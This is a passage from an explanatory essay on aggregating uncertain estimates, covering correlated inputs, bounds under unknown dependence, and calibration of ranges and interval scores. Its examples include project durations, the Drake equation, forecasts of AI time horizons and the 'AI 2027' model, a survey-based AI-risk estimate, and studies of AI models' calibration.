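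*Aggregation of Estimated Numbers of Undiscovered Mineral Deposits* (Schuenemeyer, Zientek and Box, 2011) compares the alternatives for copper in a basin in Kazakhstan. Geologists had estimated the number of undiscovered deposits in seven areas. They gave pairs of areas correlations from 0.2 to 0.75, higher for areas on the same fold in the rock. The mean total was 10.3 deposits and 24 million tonnes of copper in every case.

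| Assumption | Standard deviation (deposits) | 80% range (deposits) | 80% range (million tonnes of copper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 2.8 | 7 to 14 | 3.7 to 46 |
| Geologists' correlations | 4.3 | 5 to 16 | 2.9 to 50 |
| Total dependence | 6.5 | 3 to 16 | 1.6 to 53 |

The choice matters much less for the amount of copper than for the number of deposits, presumably because the size of each deposit is also very uncertain. It therefore makes sense to check that the correlated errors are a large part of the total error before working on the correlations.

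Correlations estimated by judgment can contradict one another. If three stages each had a standard deviation of 1 and every pair had a correlation of −0.9, the variance of their total would be 3 − 6 × 0.9 = −2.4, but a variance cannot be negative. Schuenemeyer and colleagues supply a program that tests for such contradictions and adjusts the correlations if it finds any. According to Ferson and colleagues, early versions of the commercial simulation program @Risk had no such test and could produce nonsensical results.

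### When the dependence is unknown

An analyst who knows the distribution of each input but not how the inputs are related can still bound the variance of their total, because a correlation cannot lie outside −1 to 1. For two inputs with variances of 1 and 5, Gray and colleagues show that the variance of the total must lie between 1.5 and 10.5, compared with 6 if the inputs were independent.

Percentiles are harder. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked what limits the distributions of two quantities place on the distribution of their sum, and G. D. Makarov published the answer in 1981. The upper limit rests on the same argument as the guaranteed coverage of added ranges. If x and y add up to z, the total can reach z only if the first quantity A reaches x or the second quantity B reaches y, so

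P(A + B ≥ z) ≤ P(A ≥ x) + P(B ≥ y)

One then picks the x and y that minimize the right-hand side. For two quantities that are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is 2 − z when z is above 1, however one divides z into an x and y between 0 and 1. Setting this to 25% gives z = 1.75, whereas the upper quartiles are 0.75 each and add up to 1.5.

One dependence that reaches 1.75 has B equal to 1.75 − A whenever A is in its top quarter, and equal to A otherwise. B is then in its top quarter whenever A is, and the total is exactly 1.75 a quarter of the time.

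Perfect positive dependence therefore isn't the worst case. The upper quartile of the total is the smallest value in the top quarter of totals. Under perfect positive dependence, those totals run from 1.5 to 2 and average 1.75. Within that quarter, pairing the higher values of A with the lower values of B can make every total 1.75, which raises the upper quartile from 1.5 to 1.75. Ferson and colleagues criticise authors who present perfect dependence as an upper bound, and *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform* makes the same point about financial losses. Perfect dependence is still the worst case in many simple engineering models, according to *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs* (2018), which also gives examples where it is not.

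Repeating the argument for every value of z, and for the lower limit as well, gives a probability box, a pair of curves that show the lowest and highest probability of being below each value. The table shows the results for the two-stage project, with each stage equally likely to take any time from 6 to 14 months.

| Dependence between the stages | Lower quartile (months) | Upper quartile (months) | Chance of 24 months or more |
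|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.7 | 22.3 | 12.5% |
| Perfect positive | 16 | 24 | 25% |
| Unknown | between 14 and 22 | between 18 and 26 | between 0 and 50% |

These bounds are the best possible, meaning that each one is reached under some dependence between the inputs. Regan, Ferson and Berleant point out in *Equivalence of methods for uncertainty propagation of real-valued random variables* that ordinary Monte Carlo simulation can't produce them, because a program has to draw the inputs with some particular dependence. Trying every correlation from −1 to 1 isn't enough, because the dependence that gives 26 months is not a simple correlation.

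Worst-case percentiles generally have no formula for more than two inputs, as *Robust Lambda-quantiles and extremal distributions* (2024) notes, and *The upper copula capacity* (2026) still describes the problem as difficult. But the upper quartile of a total has a simple ceiling. It cannot exceed the average of the top quarter of totals, which cannot exceed the sum of the averages of each input's top quarter. For the sixteen-stage project with normal stages, the upper quartile is therefore at most 220 months and, by symmetry, the lower quartile is at least 100.

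Partial knowledge narrows the bounds, but often not where it is most useful. Ferson and colleagues found that knowing the correlation was zero barely narrowed the bounds, and did not narrow them at all in the tails. If the planner is instead sure that the stages are at least as likely to be short together, or long together, as they would be if independent, the upper quartile in the table must lie between 20 and 25.9 months. This rules out the most optimistic cases but hardly changes the worst one.

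### Using wide bounds

One objection is that bounds this wide are useless. A planner who learns that the upper quartile is between 18 and 26 months may reasonably prefer a single figure based on a plausible guess. The extreme cases also require strange dependences, such as a second stage that is always very long when the first is fairly long, but only fairly long when the first is very long.

*Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) gives a more extreme example. A bank has 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default, and the correlation between any two is below 0.1. The worst possible once-in-a-thousand-years loss is 50 times what you would calculate if no such event had yet occurred.

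This case also shows why a wide bound can be informative. Suppose that once in a thousand years every borrower defaults, and that in all other years they default independently with a probability of about 0.9%. The correlation is then just under 0.1. In ordinary years, the bank would almost never see more than 20 defaults, so it could not tell from its records that all 1,000 borrowers might default in one year. Such a dependence is plausible, since a severe depression could have much the same effect.

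Gray and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that even imprecise results can put strict limits on the risk of extreme values. Suppose the two-stage project has a deadline of 30 months, and the duration of each stage is normal with quartiles at 8 and 12 months. Each stage has a 4.6% chance of taking 15 months or more, so the chance of missing the deadline is at most 9.2%, however the stages depend on each other. If the client accepts a 10% risk, the planner doesn't need to study the dependence. If the client accepts only 2%, the planner does need to, because the risk would be 0.9% under independence and 4.6% under perfect positive dependence.

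With many inputs, the bounds are usually too wide to support a decision. A planner cannot schedule sixteen stages from a range of 100 to 220 months. Estimating the correlation by judgement is more useful, and calculating the total for more than one value shows how much that judgement matters. The IQR of the total is 152 to 168 months under independence, 147 to 173 with a correlation of 0.1, and 141 to 179 with 0.3.

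## Forecasts built from chains of estimates

Forecasters who have no direct data on a question often split it into a chain of estimates and combine them. Both the estimates and the formula that links them may be wrong.

### A worked forecast

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

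As an illustration, suppose a forecaster wants to know when horizons will be long enough for some job but isn't sure how long that is. The forecaster's median for the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, with quartiles of 500 and 8,000 hours. For the doubling time, the quartiles are 3.0 and 4.3 months. (These ranges are invented.) If the doubling time stays constant, then

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / 27)

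The logarithm gives the number of doublings, which is 4.2 for a target of 500 hours, 6.2 for 2,000 and 8.2 for 8,000. Interval arithmetic multiplies the low ends (4.2 doublings × 3.0 months) and the high ends (8.2 doublings × 4.3 months), which gives a range of 12.6 to 35.3 months.

If both inputs are lognormal and independent, the number of doublings is normal. A numerical calculation of the combined distribution gives a median of 21.7 months and quartiles of 14.2 and 30.6 months. The range from interval arithmetic covers 63% of the probability instead of 50%.

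Adding in quadrature gives nearly the same answer by hand. Half the IQR of the number of doublings is 2, which at 3.6 months each is 7.2 months. Half the IQR of the doubling time is 0.65 months, which over 6.2 doublings is 4.0 months. Together they give an interval of 22.3 ± 8.2 months.

The target therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variance. Knowing the doubling time exactly would narrow the range to between 15 and 30 months, whereas knowing that the target was 2,000 hours would narrow it to between 19 and 27 months. The target would dominate much more without the logarithm, which turns its 16-fold range into four doublings.

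### What the forecast leaves out

The calculation treats the starting point of 27 hours as exact, but such estimates can be uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. On the log scale, an error of that size has a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. Adding it in quadrature to the target's standard deviation of 3.0 gives 3.1, so it hardly widens the forecast.

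A bias that affects every measurement would shift the whole forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating human completion times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months.

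The meaning of a horizon matters more. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most work, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour task is one that a new hire with little background knowledge could finish in two hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the job in the illustration involves that kind of work and the gap stays the same, the forecast needs about five more doublings, which add about 18 months, more than the width of the IQR.

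The doubling time may also change. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and included a prediction that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold annual growth means a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. At the pre-2024 rate, the median would be 47 months instead of 22.

Progress could speed up instead, because AI now helps to build AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's contribution probably explains most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR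 found most informative, so readers can't check much of this.

Cotra's record shows how hard such forecasts are even a few months ahead. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, but METR measured it on new, harder tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable.

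### The timelines model behind "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It came with a simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic chose most of the inputs. In the simpler of their two methods, these were the main ones:

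| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Current horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes, with no range |
| Doubling time | median 4.5 months, 80% range 2.5 to 9 |
| Horizon needed | median 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) or 10 years (Lifland) |
| Shape of the trend | 40–45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a similar chance of a constant doubling time, otherwise a slowdown |

The simulation also sped up progress as AI began to help with research.

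The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticised the model in June 2025, mainly for the accelerating trend. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes 10% less, n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. However large n is, this never exceeds 10 × T₀, which is 45 months here. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, whatever the starting point and the target. The table applies the formula, before any speed-up from AI research, with 250 hours for 1.5 months of work and 20,000 for ten years.

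| Start | Target (hours) | Constant doubling time (months) | Each doubling 10% shorter (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 250 | 206 | 45 |

A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, and the median was 2035.

The model had no range for the 10% figure, although it was one of the most important inputs. titotal also fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. When run backwards, the simulation implied that AI's help had made progress 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect on algorithmic progress was 3% to 30%.

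Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to correct several mistakes. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. At first they doubted the critique would change their median much, though Lifland later thought it might. Lifland argued that any forecast of advanced AI must rely on intuitive estimates, and that publishing a model makes those estimates easier to examine.

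On the starting point, Lifland replied that a much shorter current horizon would have made strong acceleration seem less likely, so the 40–45% chance only made sense alongside a 15-minute start. This is a reasonable defence of the original forecast, but it means that two of the inputs depended on each other. The simulation didn't include that dependence, so changing one input alone gave a misleading answer. Lifland accepted that the model behaved unreasonably for very short starting horizons.

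The forecasters preferred their second method, which estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks and then adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps. The medians for these gaps added up to about 24 months, but the median of their sum is higher because the distributions were lognormal. titotal found that the date for mastering the tasks came from the forecasters' judgement, not from the curve they had fitted to past scores.

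Lifland's May 2025 revision gave the 10% figure a range, let the acceleration start at a random point, and described in more detail how AI speeds up research. Lifland's median for the second method shifted about two years later, to 2030. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

A later model from the group ties the horizon to computing power and research effort, and includes a parameter for whether each doubling is harder or easier than the last. If every doubling is equally hard, the forecast moves later, to about 2049. One researcher argued in early 2026 that the help programmers already get from AI makes such late dates unlikely. Lifland replied that there was too little data on that help to narrow the range much.

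By November 2026, people were drawing opposite conclusions about the original scenario. Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario's horizons are more than 110 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and Google. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the pace of research and Naam the length of real tasks.

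### Are we alone?

Sandberg and colleagues simulated the Drake equation to explain the Fermi paradox. The paradox is the conflict between high estimates of N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, and the absence of any sign of them.

If N is known exactly, the chance that the galaxy has no other civilisation is about e^(−N), which is practically zero for the 64% of published estimates above 100. When N is uncertain, the average of e^(−N) can be far higher, because e^(−N) is close to 1 wherever N is small. The 30% of random draws from published estimates that were below 1 therefore raise the average considerably.

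Sandberg and colleagues then chose their own distributions. They treated six factors as equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits on a log scale, such as 100 to 10 billion years for the lifetime of a civilisation. For the remaining factor, the fraction of habitable planets where life arises, they gave the underlying rate a lognormal distribution with a median of one origin of life per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting distribution of N has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32.

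| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| N = 100 exactly | 4 in 10^44 | practically zero |
| Published estimates, redrawn at random | 30% | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' distributions | 52% | 38% |
| The same, given no signals from 1,000 nearby stars | 53% | 39% |
| The same, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

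The 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the rate at which life arises. The medians of the other six factors multiply to about 3,200, or 10^3.5. Being alone corresponds to N below 10^−10, so with the other factors at their medians, the rate must be about 10^−13.5 or less. That is 0.27 standard deviations below its median, and a normal distribution has 39% of its probability below that point.

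The width of this one distribution therefore matters more than its centre. Raising the median by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference, and setting the other factors to the most optimistic published values still leaves a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. But if the standard deviation were 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the chance would fall to about 1%. Sandberg and colleagues justify the larger figure by how little is known about the chemistry. Some models of how complex molecules form by chance give rates that differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. This seems to justify a very wide distribution, but not any particular width.

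They also treat the factors as independent, and found only modest effects from two possible links between factors, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts. Sampling from published estimates also assumes that a scientist who is optimistic about one factor is no more likely to be optimistic about the others.

### Averaging an uncertain probability

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates, borrows the redrawing method to estimate the risk that an AI system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that estimated the risk at 15%. Bates asked 42 people how likely each of six necessary steps was, given that the earlier ones had happened. A program then drew one answer per step at random, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times.

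About half the products were below 3%. One low answer can lower a product by more than one high answer can raise it, because no probability exceeds 100%. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, while changing it to 100% raises the product only to 7.8%.

Bates summarised the 5,000 products by taking the geometric mean of their odds, p/(1 − p), and converting it back to a probability, which gave 1.6%. One reader objected that a person's probability for an event should be the arithmetic mean of the products, which was 9.65%.

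The objection follows from a basic rule of probability:

P(event) = sum over all cases of P(case) × P(event in that case)

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an event has a 1% or a 49% chance. The event then happens 25% of the time, so a bet that wins $80 if it happens and loses $20 otherwise gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9%, at which the same bet would lose $11 on average. Bates's results show the same problem. They include a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, which alone adds at least 2.7 percentage points to the average risk, already more than 1.6%.

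The geometric mean is better suited to pooling several people's forecasts of the same event. In two large comparisons, it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. The reader therefore suggested using it to pool the experts' opinions on each step, then taking the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean and considered the full distribution more important than any summary.

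The distribution matters if someone can find out which case holds before acting. A homeowner who faces either a 1% or a 50% yearly risk of fire, depending on who did the wiring, should check the wiring before buying expensive insurance. If checking is impossible, only the arithmetic mean of the possible risks matters for a bet with fixed stakes.

A separate problem is that the program mixed answers from different people. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Choosing one of the two people's answers at random for each step gives a mean of 2.6%. The effect is smaller in the survey.

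| How the answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed between people | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Bates found mostly weak correlations between the answers and didn't think they undermined the method, but the correlations were enough to nearly halve the arithmetic mean.

### Wrong models and wrong inputs

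Some people worry that combining estimates carefully is a waste of effort when the formula itself may be wrong. To test this, the table keeps the two inputs from the time-horizon illustration and changes only the trend. The last row gives each of the three trends a one-third chance.

| Trend in the doubling time | Median (months) | IQR (months) | Chance of more than four years |
|---|---|---|---|
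| Constant | 22 | 14 to 31 | 4% |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 17 | 12 to 22 | 0.1% |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 29 | 17 to 44 | 20% |
| Equal mixture of the three | 21 | 14 to 31 | 8% |

Using interval arithmetic instead of the full distributions moves the ends of the range by two and five months. Changing the trend moves the upper quartile by 9 to 13 months, so the worry is justified here. Treating the choice of trend as another uncertain input hardly changes the interquartile range, because the faster and slower trends offset each other, but it doubles the chance of a wait of more than four years.

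Replacing single values with distributions in the Drake equation raises the chance of an empty galaxy from 4 in 10^44 to between 30% and 52%. No plausible rearrangement of the seven factors would have such an effect. In the survey on AI risk, the choice of mean changed the answer sixfold. Allowing the steps in that model to occur in a different order lowered the risk by only about a third, according to a follow-up essay. Combining estimates correctly therefore matters most when a forecast multiplies several factors that are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

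A mixture can only include models that somebody has thought of. If benchmark horizons are a poor guide to performance on real work, all three trends in the table give dates that are too early. titotal therefore recommends plans that would work in many futures over plans that rely on a forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that people still have to act on some estimate, and ask critics for a better model.

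Running a model backwards is a quick way to check it. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months, starting from 27 hours in November 2026, implies a horizon of about 34 minutes in March 2025. METR's figure for that month was about an hour. If the old and new tasks are comparable, the average doubling time between those dates was about 4.2 months. This fits a trend that has sped up, and it is just below the forecaster's upper quartile of 4.3. If the doubling time returned to 4.2 months, the median wait would be 26 months.

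## Reporting a wide interquartile range

The illustrative forecast of when AI time horizons will be long enough for a certain job has an interquartile range of 14 to 31 months. Half the probability lies outside that range, so outcomes will often miss it. Even with perfectly calibrated 50% ranges, the chance that ten independent forecasts all contain the outcome is about one in a thousand.

A client who reads "14 to 31 months" can't tell whether a five-year wait is nearly impossible or a risk worth insuring against.

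### From quartiles to wider ranges

The 5–95% range is 2.4 times as wide as the IQR for a normal error and 6.3 times as wide for a Cauchy error. A project stage with quartiles of 8 and 12 months therefore has a 95th percentile of about 15 months if its length is normal and 23 months if it is Cauchy. A reader who has only the quartiles must guess which distribution is closer.

For a lognormal quantity, the factor of 2.44 applies to the logs, so it becomes an exponent. If the upper quartile is R times the lower one, the 95th percentile is R^2.44 times the 5th.

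| Upper quartile ÷ lower quartile | 95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 29 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 275 | 4.3 |

If a quantity is lognormally distributed and its interquartile range runs from half the median to twice the median, a ratio of 4, there is a 5% chance that the true value is more than 5.4 times the median and a 5% chance that it is less than about a fifth of the median.

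### What to report

To use an estimate in a further calculation, a reader needs more than its quartiles. The table lists a sensible minimum to report, filled in for the time-horizon forecast.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | months from November 2026 until public AI models reach the time horizon that the job needs |
| Median | 22 |
| Quartiles | 14 and 31 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 5 and 47 |
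| Mean | 23 |
| Assumed shapes | normal for the number of doublings, lognormal for the doubling time |
| Assumed dependence | the two inputs are independent |
| Share of the variance | target about three quarters, doubling time about one quarter |
| Left out | changes in the doubling time, errors in the starting horizon |

The mean matters when a cost or benefit rises in proportion to the quantity. If each month of waiting costs $10,000 and the mean wait is 23 months, the expected cost is $230,000. For the wait, the mean and median nearly agree, but in the candyfloss estimate the mean of 45 million portions is above the upper quartile of 37 million.

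The shares of the variance show where more research would help. The last row shows what the range doesn't cover. In this forecast, the omitted changes in the doubling time could move the upper quartile by as much as 13 months.

Wide ranges for positive quantities are easier to read on a log scale. The candyfloss estimate has a 5–95% range of 0.9 to 176 million portions. Its median of 12.6 million is only 7% of the way along the bar on an ordinary axis, but in the middle on a log axis. In words, the IQR of 4.3 to 37 million can be summarised fairly as "13 million, with even odds of being within a factor of 3". A log axis can't show zero, so it wouldn't suit the time-horizon forecast, which has about a 2% chance that the target is under 27 hours. In that case models have already reached it and the remaining time is zero.

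Whole months are precise enough when the inputs are guesses. Rounding the quartiles from 14.2 and 30.6 to 14 and 31 raises the coverage by one or two percentage points. Rounding is best done only at the end, with hard limits rounded outwards. An upper limit of 24.3 months becomes 25, because the value could exceed 24.

The label on a range should identify its ends as hard limits or percentiles. If two independent stages are each equally likely to take any time from 6 to 14 months, the total has hard limits of 12 and 28 months and an interquartile range of 17.7 to 22.3 months.

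### Are people's ranges calibrated?

A forecaster's 50% ranges are calibrated if half of them contain the true value. Researchers usually check this by comparing the hit rate over many questions with the stated coverage, as *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* describes. If the hit rate is too low, the ranges are too narrow on average, which psychologists call overprecision.

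In a 1969 study by Alpert and Raiffa, about 33% of true values fell inside people's interquartile ranges, rather than the intended 50%. If the errors were normal and centred on the estimates, the ranges would have needed to be 1.6 times as wide to contain 50%. But according to a passage quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), Alpert and Raiffa thought it was not enough to tell everyone to widen their ranges, because results varied a lot between people and between questions.

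Ranges with higher stated coverage have also done badly. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as half the time. In the experiment in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, average hit rates for 90% ranges were between 30% and 35%, whether participants used a Fermi-style method, considered the opposite of their first answer, or did neither. Most of the ranges that missed were too high, so if they had been widened equally on both sides, much of the added width would not have helped.

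Soll and colleagues think people know that their knowledge is limited but don't know how to spread out the probability to allow for it. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern offers a different explanation, that people don't take the percentage literally. When researchers asked participants how many of their ten 90% ranges were correct, the average answer was six. People also do better when asked for each end of the range separately, such as a number they are 95% sure is below the true value.

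Evidence from software developers also supports this explanation. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that developers estimating how long tasks would take gave equally wide ranges whether they were asked for 50%, 75% or 90% confidence. With normal errors, their 90% ranges should have been 2.4 times as wide as their 50% ranges. A range given without much thought about the percentage is therefore probably closer to an IQR than to a 90% range, which is a reason to ask experts for quartiles. Knowing this doesn't correct calculations that have already used such a range as a 90% range, whatever the expert meant.

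Experience and regular feedback don't reliably cure overconfidence. Every quarter, the Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists to assign probabilities to ranges of US growth and inflation. A study of 16,559 forecasts since 1968 found that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but correct 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024). When they were completely certain, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

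*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, gives a more mixed picture of the same survey. It divides the squared forecast errors from 1982 to 2022 by the variances that the forecasters' own probabilities implied, a ratio that would average 1 for a calibrated forecaster. The ratio was between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead, so the forecasters were overconfident, but it was below 1 for forecasts less than a year ahead, so there they were too cautious.

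If the errors were normal, ratios of 2 and 4 would lower the coverage of an IQR to 37% and 26%. However, the estimates are imprecise, and for inflation none is clearly different from 1. Averaging over all horizons would also hide the change from caution to overprecision, so forecasters who track their accuracy should score short-range and long-range forecasts separately.

### Are AI models' ranges calibrated?

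Researchers have tested the ranges that AI models give for numerical estimates in several ways. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and let the models search an archive of older news articles. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used Fermi problems, which call for rough estimates.

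| Test | Stated coverage | Ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 62% to 79%, depending on the model |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and settings |
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 65% on average |

The questions differ too much to rank the models across rows, but the ranges were too narrow in all three tests. More capable models did better within the first two tests. In Hobor and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 10%. But skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee better numerical answers. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) had models analyse invented data sets whose true answers the researchers knew. GPT-6 Astra got 96% of the right-or-wrong tasks correct and GLM 5.3 got 73%, yet GLM 5.3 did at least as well on the numerical tasks, some of which required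 ranges.

Large quantities were the hardest to cover in Qin and Andriushchenko's test. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Estimates that multiply several factors are often that large.

### Narrow inputs give narrow totals

If the input ranges are too narrow, combining them exactly gives a range for the total that is also too narrow. Suppose the planner's interquartile range for each stage contains the true value 33% of the time, the rate Alpert and Raiffa found, and that the errors are normal, independent and centred on the medians. The planner's 50% range for the total then also contains the true total 33% of the time, whether there are two stages or sixteen.

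Interval arithmetic happens to do better on short projects, because its excess width makes up for the narrow inputs. Adding these quartiles gives a range with 46% coverage for two stages and 54% for three, close to the intended 50%, but 92% for sixteen. Someone who checked interval arithmetic against a few small projects could easily conclude that it worked.

A small bias in every input does more damage than ranges that are too narrow. If the true median of each stage is 11 months instead of 10, but the spread is right, the range of 8 to 12 months still covers 48% of outcomes for a single stage, and no practical test would detect the bias. For sixteen independent stages, the true median total is 176 months, while the planner's IQR is 152 to 168. That range covers only 23% of outcomes, because the one-month biases add up to 16 months while the random errors largely cancel.

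### Checking ranges against outcomes

The simplest check on 50% ranges is to count hits, the outcomes that fall inside their ranges, but it takes many forecasts. With 20 independent ranges, a calibrated forecaster gets between 6 and 14 hits 96% of the time, and a forecaster whose true coverage is 33% does so 70% of the time. With 100 ranges, the calibrated forecaster gets between 40 and 60 hits 96% of the time, while the one with 33% coverage gets fewer than 40 about 90% of the time. The check takes even more forecasts if the outcomes share a cause, as with twenty countries' growth in the same year.

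Counting the misses above and below the range separately helps. If a forecaster has 20 hits out of 40 and 18 of the 20 misses are above the range, the forecasts are too low, even though the hit rate looks calibrated.

Hit rates have another weakness, which is that one can cheat. A forecaster who gives absurdly wide ranges half the time and absurdly narrow ones the other half will reach 50%. An interval score removes the incentive by charging for both width and misses:

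score = (U − L) + (2/α) × M

where L and U are the ends of the range, α is the probability that the range leaves outside, and M is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end, or zero if the outcome is inside. Lower scores are better. For an IQR, α is 0.5, so every month of a miss costs 4 points.

Suppose one planner gives the correct IQR for the sum of two independent normal stages, 17.2 to 22.8 months, and another adds the stages' quartiles to get 16 to 24. If the project takes 21 months, both ranges contain the outcome, and the planners' interval scores are 5.6 and 8, where lower is better. If it takes 25 months, the first planner scores 5.6 + 4 × 2.2 = 14.4 and the second scores 8 + 4 × 1 = 12.

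With a penalty of 4, planners get the best average score by reporting their true quartiles. Raising the upper end by a small amount d always adds d to the score, but it reduces the penalty by 4d whenever the outcome is above the range. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 25% chance of being above the range, so the best upper end is the upper quartile. The same argument applies to the lower end. If the project's length is normal with quartiles at 17.2 and 22.8 months, the correct range scores 10.7 on average. The range of 16 to 24 scores 11.0, and a range half as wide as the correct one scores 11.3. These differences are small, so a few outcomes can't show which planner is better.

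When forecasts cover quantities of very different sizes, the largest ones dominate the average score. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logs of the range and the outcome before scoring. On this log score, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5.4 because its ranges were tighter and its coverage was only slightly lower (74.6% against 75.3%).

A record of past misses can also help correct future ranges. Hobor and colleagues did this with conformal prediction. On 30% of the questions, they divided the distance between each estimate and the true value by the width of the stated range. They used roughly the 95th percentile of those ratios to set the width of the ranges for the remaining questions, and coverage rose close to 95% in most cases. Epstein and colleagues used a similar correction to bring 99% ranges to the right coverage, which lowered the average interval score by 54%.

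For an IQR, the forecaster would use the median ratio of error to range width instead of the 95th percentile. If the median past error was 0.8 range-widths, each new range should extend 0.8 of its original width either side of the estimate instead of 0.5.

This correction assumes that future questions resemble past ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. It measured confidence in answers, not ranges, but a multiplier learned on hard questions could well make ranges for easy ones too wide.

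### How readers react to ranges

Readers' reactions to the width of a range can depend on the question they are asked. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an early experiment in which participants found a precise estimate more believable than a wider range that contained it. This is a logical error, because the wider range must be at least as likely to be right. But when the researcher asked other participants which statement made them more sceptical, they also chose the precise one.

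A wide range also damages a forecaster's credibility less when readers already think the subject is unpredictable. Most people expect precision in medicine but not in political forecasting. In experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc, participants trusted ranges more than single numbers for weather forecasts and climate projections.

Readers have particular trouble interpreting outcomes that fall outside a 50% range, as the ratings of the two flood forecasts showed. Reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles alongside the quartiles gives them a second range that will usually contain the outcome. Stating that half of all outcomes should fall outside the IQR may also help, although adding percentages made no detectable difference to ratings in the experiment with Norwegian students.

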